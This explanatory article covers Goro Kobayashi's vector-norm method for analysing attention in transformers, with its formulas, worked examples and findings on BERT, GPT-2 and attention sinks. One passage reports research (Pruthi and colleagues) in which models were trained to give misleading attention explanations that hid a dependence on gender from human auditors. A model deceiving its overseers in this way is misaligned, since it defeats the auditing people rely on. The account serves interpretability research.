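# Goro Kobayashi's vector-norm analysis of attention in transformers

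## Kobayashi and the dispute over attention weights

An attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies determine how much a transformer's attention mechanism passes from one word to another.

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and attention is the component that carries information between words. Attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, are easy to extract and make attractive heat maps, so in the late 2010s many researchers read them as a record of which words a model relied on. Goro Kobayashi, a Japanese researcher in natural language processing, objected to this practice while still a student. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues called the practice weight-based analysis and proposed replacing it with norm-based analysis, which measures the size of each word's contribution by the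 length, or norm, of the vector that the word contributes.

Kobayashi's co-authors on that paper, Tatsuki Kuribayashi, Sho Yokoi and Kentaro Inui, also co-wrote all the main papers that followed. Kobayashi began a bachelor's degree in engineering at Tohoku University in 2016, with Inui as adviser, then earned a master's degree there and, in March 2025, a doctorate in information science. The doctoral work, on the internal mechanisms of transformer language models, won the Ikushi Prize of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, which chose 19 recipients from 177 candidates that year. Since April 2025 Kobayashi has been an engineer at the company Preferred Networks, on the post-training team, which tunes language models after their initial training on text. Kobayashi has also held a visiting post at Tohoku's Center for Language AI Research since July 2025 to study attention sinks, tokens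 that receive large weights although they carry little information, and co-wrote two papers on them that came out in March 2026. The center's aims include alignment and safety research, according to Tohoku University's *組織 Organization* page.

The papers state mostly scientific aims. The 2020 paper presents its findings as useful for understanding transformers and perhaps for designing better ones, for instance with an attention mechanism that can collect almost nothing when there is nothing to collect. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) call interpreting the internals of transformers "a pivotal goal". They also remark that such methods may in future help explain biased behaviour, such as gender bias, as do Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) in the ethics note of *Incorporating Residual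 and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. None of the three papers tests the method on a biased model. Kobayashi (2024) brought together the main findings of these papers in a lecture whose title translates as "Understanding Transformer language models from their internal behaviour", recorded in Tohoku University's *Talk at NLP Colloquium* (2024).

### The parts of a transformer layer

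A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector based partly on the other tokens. The vector for "bank" can therefore differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These are the attention weights, written α. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an output matrix. Applying the output matrix to each value before adding gives the same result. A token's value after the output matrix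 is applied is called its transformed vector, f(x), and the token contributes α times f(x) to the update.

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2. If the first token's transformed vector has length 0.5 and the second's has length 10, their contributions have lengths 0.4 and 2, so the second token contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight.

Three further components complete the layer. The residual connection adds a component's unchanged input to its output, so attention adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. Layer normalization gives a vector a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scaling and bias. The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately and holds about two-thirds of a typical layer's parameters. It has its own residual connection and layer normalization.

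Most of the evidence comes from two models, BERT and GPT-2. BERT learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each. BERT's input also contains special tokens that don't stand for words, with [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end and between two passages. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word using only the text before it. BERT normalizes after each residual addition, while GPT-2 normalizes before attention and before the feed-forward network.

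### Does attention explain a prediction?

The dispute over attention weights began before Kobayashi's work, with simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention mechanism on top. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and substantially different weights should give a different prediction. They did not consistently find either pattern.

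To test agreement, they ranked words by attention weight and again by gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes with small changes to the input. The average rank correlation was about 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and around 0.1 on a task that separated hockey posts from baseball posts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the second test, they shuffled the weights at random and also searched for the most different set of weights that kept the prediction within a small margin of the original. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste". The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as hospital notes that indicated diabetes, where a few words determine the answer.

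Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth either, and that the attention mechanism might never produce the weights their search found. They also identified the probable source of the problem. A recurrent network blends each word's vector with those of its neighbours before attention is applied, so the weight at the position of "waste" applies to a mixture of words. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that kept the words separate, the correlation on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

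Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that is easier for attention to pass. They ignored everything that happens before the attention layer and asked only whether the weights correctly rank that layer's own inputs by importance. They deleted the input with the largest weight, rescaled the rest and found that the classifier usually made the same decision. In their main model, across four datasets, between 84 and 90 percent of documents kept the same label both when the top input was deleted and when a random one was, although that model typically weighed ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy explains some of this, since any one of several sentences may show that a question is about sport. Their next result is harder to explain by redundancy. They deleted inputs in order of importance until the decision flipped, and in ten of 16 models a gradient ranking needed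 fewer deletions than the attention ranking on more than half of the test documents. Attention still often did better than a random order. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and no basis for justifying a decision.

The main reply came within months. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the counterfactual weights. They argued that a model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so overwriting the weights by hand, separately for each example, gives weights that no trained model computed. They also argued that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", meaning that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

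They backed this with experiments. One froze all weights at equal values, and on two news datasets performance barely moved (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets could not reveal much about attention in the first place. For a fairer adversary, they trained a complete second model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Such models exist, which is a real concession to the other side. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter handed the weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation, the original weights were usually far more useful:

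| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The scores are F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On both sets of film reviews, the adversary's weights did worse than no weighting. Learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for a task. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which match what drives the model. They left open whether learned weights faithfully explain how a particular model reached a particular decision.

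In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models with an extra penalty for putting attention weight on chosen words, so the models themselves produced the misleading weights. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data that made gender a useful clue. In a version of BERT, the average weight on gendered words fell from 13.9 percent to 0.01 percent while accuracy stayed at 97.2 percent. Without the gendered words, accuracy was 95.0 percent. Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies from a recurrent model. They judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the manipulated attention. They agreed almost perfectly, but the panel was tiny. The experiment is worrying for anyone who wants to audit a model because it shows what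 a developer with a motive could do, but it does not show how often ordinary training hides a dependence in this way.

Pruthi and colleagues also examined how the information got through. The recurrent models had copied it into neighbouring words. One of them still identified gender correctly more than 99 percent of the time when the weights on gendered words were forced to zero. Their simplest model could not copy information this way because it applied attention directly to separate word vectors. Instead, the vectors of the penalized words grew much longer during training, which made up for their small weights. Vector length is the second factor in Kobayashi's analysis, and the penalty on attention weights encouraged the model to use it.

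### Large weights with little effect

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through an ordinary BERT and found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. A token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage, as [SEP] does, would get about one sixty-fourth if the heads spread their weights evenly. The researchers rejected the idea that [SEP] might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because the heads that update [SEP] put over 90 percent of their weight on the [SEP] tokens themselves.

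Clark and colleagues proposed instead that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs. It mostly puts its weight on [SEP] for words that are not nouns, since they have no such link to make. In support, Clark and colleagues measured how sensitive BERT's masked-word predictions are to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, where the weights on [SEP] become large, the predictions are barely sensitive to them.

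This is persuasive, but it doesn't explain how a head can put most of its weight on a token and take almost nothing from it. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed that the transformed vector of [SEP] is short, and their measurements in BERT supported this. A short vector is also consistent with the low sensitivity, because changing a weight moves the head's output by an amount proportional to the length of the vector behind that weight. Low sensitivity alone could not have proved that the vector is short, since a long vector pointing in a direction that later layers ignore would also have little effect. *A Primer in BERTology (2020)*, a survey of research on BERT, soon reported both the no-op hypothesis and the norm-based result.

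Others had already tried to correct the weights. In 2020, Gino Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on a head's output. This part exists whenever the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions, usually 64. With 120 tokens and 64 dimensions, the weights can be altered in dozens of independent ways without changing the weighted sum. This is an algebraic counterpart, inside a single transformer head, to Jain and Wallace's finding. But Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the correction depends on the length of the text and treats a weight as either cancelled or not, whereas the length of a vector varies by degrees.

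Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema addressed a different omission with "attention rollout", also from 2020. Raw weights leave out the residual connection, so Abnar and Zuidema averaged each layer's table of weights with a table in which every token draws only on itself, then multiplied the results layer by layer to trace the last layer back to the input words. The averaging assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. Kobayashi and colleagues objected in 2021 that nothing justified this split, and set out to measure the proportion. Rollout also starts from the raw weights, so a large weight on a short vector still counts in full.

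Kobayashi explains why attention weights mislead about a component's output, but does not settle whether attention explains a prediction. A vector can be long and still not affect the prediction if later layers cancel it or do not use it. A token's vector in the middle of the network is also already a blend of several words, a difficulty Jain and Wallace encountered with recurrent networks. Measuring the vector's length does not separate those words. Kobayashi and colleagues cite the dispute in their review of related work and claim only to describe more accurately what the attention mechanism does.

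A year later, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) still called the use of attention for interpretability "an open discussion". Kobayashi and others have since asked a similar question about attribution methods, the wider family of techniques that assign credit to parts of the input. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) gave language models a series of worked examples, most of them ambiguous and only one of which revealed the rule. They therefore knew in advance which example mattered, whereas Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith had no known answer to check against. One simple attribution method was best at finding the decisive example, and gradient-based methods generally did worse as models got larger.

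## Dividing a layer's output among its input tokens

Norm-based analysis needs a component's output written as a sum of vectors, one for each input token. Attention nearly has that form already, and the residual connection and layer normalization need only a little rearranging. The feed-forward network is harder because its output does not naturally split into such a sum, so the analyst has to choose a rule for splitting it.

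### Attention

A token's transformed vector depends on its vector x, a value matrix W_V, a bias b_V (a learned vector that is the same for every token) and the output matrix W_O. Since matrix multiplication distributes over sums, a head's output y_i for token i is exactly

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

In the notation of Kobayashi and colleagues, token j's contribution is therefore ||α_ij f(x_j)||.

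Suppose a head updates a token from a separator, a word and the token itself, and that vectors have only two dimensions:

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Weighted vector | Norm | Share of total norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 | 8% |
| Word | 0.2 | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 54% |
| Itself | 0.1 | (−1, 3) | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 38% |

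The separator has 70 percent of the weight but only about 8 percent of the total length. The weighted vectors add up to (0.37, 0.5), which is the head's output.

A layer has several heads, and a token's total contribution is the sum of its weighted vectors across them. The size of that contribution is the norm of the sum. If a second head contributed (−0.4, −0.2) from the word, the two heads' vectors would cancel and the word would add nothing to the layer's attention output, but adding their norms would give 0.89. Kobayashi and colleagues added the vectors first when they combined heads in a translation model. However, they averaged norms computed separately for each head to get their layer averages for BERT, so cancellation between heads doesn't show up in those averages.

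### The residual connection and layer normalization

The residual connection adds the token's own vector x_i to what the token contributed through attention. If x_i is (2, 1) in the example, the token's own part grows from (−0.1, 0.3) to (1.9, 1.3).

To standardize a vector y, layer normalization subtracts the mean m(y) of its elements and divides by their standard deviation s(y). The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits without trouble. The standard deviation does not split, but it is a single number for the whole vector, and dividing every part by that number gives the right total. If y is the sum of parts y_j, and γ and β are the learned scale and bias, then

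LN(y) = Σ_j g_y(y_j) + β, with g_y(y_j) = ((y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. With this "distributive law", Kobayashi and colleagues extended the analysis in 2021 to the whole attention block.

They then sorted the parts into those that come from other tokens and those that come from the token itself, whether through attention or the residual connection. The context-mixing ratio is the norm of the first group's sum divided by the total of that norm and the norm of the second group's sum. In the example, the separator and the word together contribute (0.47, 0.2), with a norm of 0.51. The context's share is 90 percent by attention weight, 62 percent by norm for attention alone, and 18 percent by norm with the residual connection included. The fixed even split in attention rollout would give 45 percent.

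The two-dimensional example can't usefully be extended to layer normalization, because subtracting the mean from two numbers always leaves a number and its negative. In the formula, every part is divided by the same s(y), which cancels out of the ratio, so only subtracting the mean and scaling by γ can change the ratio. If γ is small in the dimensions where attention produces its largest values, normalization lowers the context's share.

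These formulas follow BERT's order of components. Models with a different order need their own version, although the algebra is similar. For example, *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives a derivation for the attention blocks of Llama and Qwen, two families of models that predict the next word.

### The feed-forward network

The feed-forward network multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to each element of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The network handles each token separately, but after attention a token's vector contains parts from several tokens, and the network can strengthen some of these parts and weaken others. Of the three steps, only the activation function does not distribute over sums.

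ReLU is an activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose one element receives 3 from one token and −2 from another. ReLU outputs 1, the sum of the two. Applying ReLU to each input separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, so the norms of those parts would measure contributions to an output that the network never produced.

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore needed a rule that assigns contributions adding up to the actual output. They took one from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which calls this property completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. A contribution of 3 means three units of output only if all the contributions add up to the output.

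The rule is called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies each input's average gradient by how much that input changes along the line. The results add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and at the baseline. ReLU and the other common activation functions output 0 at 0, so with a baseline of zero that difference is the whole output. In the example, the total rises from 0 to 1 along the line and the gradient of ReLU is 1 throughout, so the two tokens get 3 and −2.

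The integral is simple here because the activation g depends only on the total input S. Its average gradient between 0 and S is g(S)/S, so each token's part is its own input times g(S)/S. This factor is the same for every token within an element but differs between elements, so the balance between tokens can change. If we add a second element that receives 1 from the first token and −4 from the second, its total is −3, so its output and both parts are 0. The activation then changes the tokens' vectors from (3, 1) and (−2, −4) to (3, 0) and (−2, 0), which raises the first token's share of the total norm from 41 to 60 percent.

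*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) had already used the factor g(S)/S, as the slope of a straight line through zero. Kobayashi and colleagues call this a coarse linear approximation and describe their own division as free of approximation. The contrast is mistaken, because the two rules give identical parts, biases aside. The short formula also removes the need for the numerical integration that Kobayashi and colleagues used. They warn that their analysis would take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. Some of that computation would remain with the formula, since the analysis still has to track a vector for every pair of tokens.

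More than one rule satisfies completeness. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. For 3 and −2 it gives 2 and −1, which also add up to 1. Kobayashi and colleagues ruled it out because it was too slow. On a 15-token input to a very small BERT, it took more than 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took less than a second. They compared the two methods on ten short inputs and found similar changes in the attention maps, which is mildly reassuring, although the model had only two layers.

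The rules can disagree about a single element. If two tokens contribute 2 and −3, the total is −1 and ReLU outputs 0. Integrated gradients assign 0 to both tokens, even though the output would have been 2 without the second. The Shapley value assigns 1 to the first token and −1 to the second.

The steps after the activation (the second matrix, the residual connection and layer normalization) split as before. The formulas in the paper's appendix seem to contain an error, because they add back only part of the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network, the part that belongs to the token being updated. That vector is already a mixture, so every token's part belongs in the sum, and without the others the total is incomplete. The error may be in the write-up rather than in the computation.

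### Why not use plain gradients?

Kobayashi and colleagues had argued against plain gradients before they adopted integrated gradients. If b = ka, the gradient of b with respect to a is k, regardless of a's size. They considered judging a's contribution by k the same mistake as judging a token's contribution by its attention weight, because both ignore the size of what the coefficient multiplies. They made the same objection in 2021 to the gradient-based part of Gino Brunner and colleagues' work. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by multiplying the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline.

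Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their 2020 paper that the comparison is a linear simplification. Changing x_j also changes the attention weights, so the gradient of a head's output contains more than α. The objection also doesn't apply to a common variant that multiplies the gradient by the input. In the linear case, this product is ka, which is the whole contribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point.

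"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example of how gradients can fail when a function is flat at the actual input. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient times the input is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Averaging the gradient over that range and multiplying by the change in x gives the correct total of 1. For an activation function inside a transformer, this is a better reason to prefer integrated gradients than the linear example is.

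### What the sum holds fixed

For a given input, the sum is exact, but it treats the attention weights and the spread s(y) as fixed, although both depend on the input. If the separator is removed from the worked example and the other two tokens keep their scores, their weights rise from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33. The head's output then goes from (0.37, 0.5) to (1, 1.67), which is about three times as long. The separator supplied only 8 percent of the total norm, but it kept the output small by taking up attention weight. The norm measures the size of the vector that came from a token, so it doesn't show what the head would output without that token.

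The treatment of biases is a choice that changed between papers. The 2020 and 2021 papers keep b_V inside f(x). Since the weights add up to 1, this divides one fixed vector, b_V W_O, among the tokens in proportion to their weights. The 2020 paper omits a further bias that follows the output matrix, on the grounds that a fixed vector has nothing to do with interaction between tokens, and the 2021 analysis omits β for a similar reason. The feed-forward paper takes b_V out of the tokens' parts as well and puts the biases in a separate term, which receives its own share at the activation as if it were another token.

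Moving b_V out of the tokens' parts can change their shares considerably. Suppose b_V W_O is (−0.9, 0) in the worked example. The separator's transformed vector, (0.1, 0), is then the sum of (1, 0) from its input and (−0.9, 0) from the bias. Removing the bias from every token's part raises the separator's share of the total norm from 8 to 43 percent, while the head's output stays the same. The 2020 version is better for judging whether a head adds almost nothing when it attends to [SEP], because it measures the vector that the head would output if all its weight went there.

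Modarressi and colleagues instead distribute the biases among the tokens, so that the parts add up to the model's final scores. Each token's share depends on the length of its vector and how closely that vector lines up with the bias, whether it points the same way or the opposite way. They chose this rule partly because of preliminary results and accept that other rules are possible.

The zero baseline raises a similar difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an image classifier, but several baselines can meet that condition. Suppose a ReLU element receives 3 and −2 from two tokens and −0.5 from a bias, for an output of 0.5. From a baseline of zero, the parts are 3, −2 and −0.5, which sum to 0.5. If the baseline keeps the bias and removes only the tokens, ReLU still outputs 0 at the baseline, but the tokens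 get 1.5 and −1, which also sum to 0.5, so both divisions are complete.

### Length and direction

Measuring a contribution by its norm discards its direction. For example, if two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the output is (1, 0). By norm, the second token gets 40 percent of the credit, although its contribution points in the opposite direction to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, keep the direction by measuring how far each contribution extends along the output, as a fraction of the output's length. This share equals the attention weight, times the length of the transformed vector relative to the output's, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The shares add up to 100 percent and can be negative.

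Here the shares are 300 and −200 percent, which shows the conflict but is awkward to read as a division of credit. In the worked example, where little cancels out, the separator, the word and the token itself get 7, 64 and 29 percent, not far from their shares by norm. ALTI, a rival measure, also accounts for direction, which the norm discards.

The norm is more reliable when it is small. A short weighted vector can move the output only a short distance, whereas a long one may cancel against others. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses the rule that a sum of vectors can never be longer than the total of their lengths to explain why attending to tokens with short value vectors has almost no effect. However, "short" is relative to what remains after cancellation. If three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 0.1), the first two cancel and the output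 comes entirely from the third, which has the smallest norm.

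## What the norms show inside BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

The best-known result of norm-based analysis is about tokens with short transformed vectors. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on the 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used to study attention weights. Each passage had two consecutive paragraphs and averaged 122 tokens. For every head and every pair of tokens, Kobayashi's team recorded the attention weight α and the length of the transformed vector f(x).

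### Special tokens and frequent words

If all the transformed vectors in a head had the same length, norms would rank the tokens exactly as the weights do. But the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22 percent of the mean, and in the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. A few tokens can differ greatly from the rest without raising the percentage much. If three of a passage's 122 tokens had vectors of length zero and all the others were equally long, it would be only 16 percent.

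[CLS], [SEP], periods and commas received large weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported, but their weighted vectors were generally short. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. The correlation was weaker for [CLS] (−0.34) and for commas and periods (−0.25), and close to zero for all other tokens (−0.06). The [SEP] results support the hypothesis that attention to [SEP] is a no-op. However, the correlations pool all 144 heads, whose vectors may differ in general length, so they may partly reflect differences between heads.

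These tokens are also among the most frequent in BERT's training data. Of roughly 30,000 vocabulary items, the period ranks second, the comma third, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tested whether other frequent words also have short vectors. They averaged each token's weight and vector length over all heads and compared both with its frequency rank, where 1 is the most frequent. The rank correlation was 0.75 for length and 0.06 for weight, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors, but weight was almost unrelated to frequency.

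When special tokens, periods and commas are excluded, the correlations are 0.69 for vector length and 0.28 for attention weight, according to a footnote. The result for length holds up, but among ordinary words the weights also tend to be somewhat higher for rarer ones. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT reduces the influence of frequent words because they carry little information. That is plausible, but a correlation with frequency can't show why the vectors for frequent words are short.

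### How much context enters a token's vector

The 2021 study covered 32 masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words as BERT does. They included BERT in several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and a revised training procedure. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the context-mixing ratio in five ways, adding one component of the attention block at a time and including attention rollout's fixed even split for comparison. The table gives average ratios in percent:

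| Model | Layers | Attention weights | Attention rollout | Attention norms | With residual connection | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 97.4 | 48.7 | 87.0 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 97.1 | 48.6 | 85.2 | 22.3 | 18.8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 95.6 | 47.8 | 83.4 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 96.2 | 48.1 | 85.3 | 29.6 | 27.2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 95.5 | 47.8 | 85.7 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
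| BERT-tiny | 2 | 94.1 | 47.1 | 90.4 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 96.7 | 48.4 | 87.8 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 95.8 | 47.9 | 84.4 | 19.6 | 16.2 |

The residual connection makes by far the largest difference. The low ratio in BERT-base held across training runs, with the 25 copies averaging 17.5 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4. It also held for text other than Wikipedia, as film reviews, news and a collection of sentence pairs all gave between 18.3 and 18.6 percent. Individual tokens varied much more, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent.

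The residual connection adds a token's vector at full length. If attention produced vectors of about the same length, the ratio would be near 50 percent, so attention's output must be much shorter than its input. Kobayashi and colleagues gave two reasons. They estimated that the value and output matrices in BERT-base shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length. Attention also puts much of its weight on tokens whose transformed vectors are short. Layer normalization lowers the ratio further, which they attributed to a learned scale γ that favours the residual part.

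This explanation fits BERT-base and BERT-large better than the other models. In RoBERTa-base, the matrices lengthen a typical vector by 30 percent, yet the mixing ratio is only 16.2 percent. In RoBERTa-large and BERT-tiny, layer normalization hardly changes the ratio. The estimate of shrinking assumes that all heads in a layer use the same weights and that the tokens' vectors are similar. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which might explain RoBERTa-base's low ratio, but the study did not test this.

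In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, the ratio was 19 to 30 percent for [MASK], the token that stands in for a hidden word, compared with 15 to 20 percent overall. This is consistent with BERT's training, in which the model must predict a masked word from the context but only has to preserve what is already there for most other tokens.

In BERT-base, frequent words took in more context than rare ones, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between frequency rank and mixing ratio. The correlation was stronger in BERT-large (−0.71), absent in BERT-medium (−0.02) and reversed in the three smallest models (0.19 to 0.42). Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that only larger models have the capacity to learn this pattern. But the models differ in both depth and width, and even the 25 copies of BERT-base averaged only −0.36, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

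### Does a low ratio mean that attention matters little?

Other researchers had removed many attention heads from transformers, or replaced their learned weights with equal ones, and lost little performance. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed that the low mixing ratio may explain this, because the residual connection and layer normalization reduce most of what attention contributes.

That may be right about individual heads, but it is weak evidence about attention as a whole. The equal weights in those experiments still bring in context, so the results show only that a head can do without its particular weights. Without attention, BERT would have only a masked word's position to predict it from.

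A low ratio in each layer can still add up to a lot of mixing. If a token kept 81 percent of its own content in every layer, these shares multiplied, and the feed-forward blocks left them unchanged, the token would keep 0.81 to the 12th power, or about 8 percent, after 12 layers. The same calculation gives about 2 percent for BERT-large and 39 percent for BERT-tiny, although BERT-large has the lowest ratio per layer and BERT-tiny the highest. Real shares don't simply multiply, because vectors can cancel or reinforce each other. Gino Brunner and colleagues had found that the original word can usually still be identified from a token's internal vector, especially in the earlier layers. That finding is compatible with heavy mixing, because a small remainder may be enough to identify a word.

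### What the feed-forward network changes

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the feed-forward network changes the balance among the tokens already mixed into a vector. They analyzed 11 masked language models and two models that predict the next word, GPT-2 and the small OPT-125M. To compare attention maps from before and after the network, they calculated the rank correlation between all their cells and subtracted it from 1. A score of 0 means that the order of the contributions stayed the same.

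The average change was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest changes came in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2. Layer normalization changed the maps more, by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. These scores count every cell equally, so reshuffling many negligible contributions could produce a sizeable change.

The researchers then looked at which pairs of tokens the feed-forward network amplified most. They found pieces of a single word, words that form a fixed expression or a name, and repetitions of the same word. They drew up seven categories from early observations like these, and one researcher used them to label the 50 most amplified pairs in each layer. For comparison, the same person labelled 50 random pairs and 50 random pairs of neighbouring tokens. The amplified pairs fell into the categories more distinctively than the random ones.

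This is suggestive, but the researchers derived the categories from the kind of data they then labeled, and no second person checked the labels. They also considered whether the network simply strengthens words that often occur together. Across all pairs, amplification correlated with co-occurrence at only 0.06 to 0.14, which rules this out as a general rule, although co-occurrence could still matter for the top 50 pairs.

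Most of the change then disappears. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding the two moves the map back towards its earlier state. Layer normalization moves it back further, because the network's output has very large values in a few dimensions where γ tends to be small. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1 percent of dimensions with the lowest γ, about eight of 768, the average change attributed to the feed-forward network fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. Ali Modarressi and colleagues had reported a related effect in 2022, when they found that BERT's two layer normalizations counteract each other.

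Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that these dimensions act as flags for a possible change in the mixture, which layer normalization then rejects. A less interesting possibility is that the measured change may reflect little about the other dimensions, because Euclidean length squares each element and a few large values can dominate it. In a vector with eight elements of 30 and 760 elements of 1, the eight supply about 90 percent of the squared length. In GPT-2, cancellation is also limited to the copy of the vector that the next component reads, because layer normalization acts only on that copy. The residual connection carries the large values onward.

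### From [SEP] to attention sinks

Most large language models attend only to the preceding text, and their attention sink is usually the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reported sinks across language models, including small ones, and found that the sinks emerge during pre-training.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The first token's vectors were short, as those of [SEP] are in BERT. Their median length was between 5 and 30 percent of the typical length in the same head. The study measured these vectors before multiplication by the output matrix, which f(x) includes, so the comparison with f(x) is close but not exact.

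However, a token with a short value vector can still make a large contribution. Mudarisov and colleagues also multiplied each value vector's length by its attention weight, and the sink most often had the largest product in about 51 percent of the heads in Gemma-7B and 60 percent of those in Llama-3.2-1B. Suppose a sink gets 60 percent of the weight and its vector has length 0.1, while the other vectors have length 1. The sink contributes 0.06. If 500 other tokens share the remaining 40 percent, each contributes 0.0008 on average, so the sink is the largest single contributor even though the others add up to 0.4. The 2020 figures for BERT seem to compare totals for whole categories, and ordinary words make up about nine-tenths of the tokens. The figures show that [SEP] contributes little compared with all ordinary words together, but it could still contribute more than any one of them.

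Kobayashi returned to the question as last author of a paper by Ohashi, Kiya and colleagues (2026), *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*, whose title proposes interpreting attention sinks as bias terms. They compared the vector that the first token, the sink, adds in each layer with the sum of the other tokens' vectors. In most layers of five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the sink's vector was 0.2 to 0.5 times as long as that sum. It was also nearly constant, with only about 1 to 10 percent of its squared length varying with the text or the position, compared with almost all of it for ordinary tokens.

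If the vector really is a constant, a precomputed average should be able to replace it. The researchers made this substitution in every layer, and in a separate test they deleted the vector. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Model | Attention has its own bias | Original perplexity | Increase with the average | Increase with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
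| Mistral-7B | No | 6.94 | 0.16 | 2.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | No | 7.00 | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 10.44 | 7.31 | 4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 11.25 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
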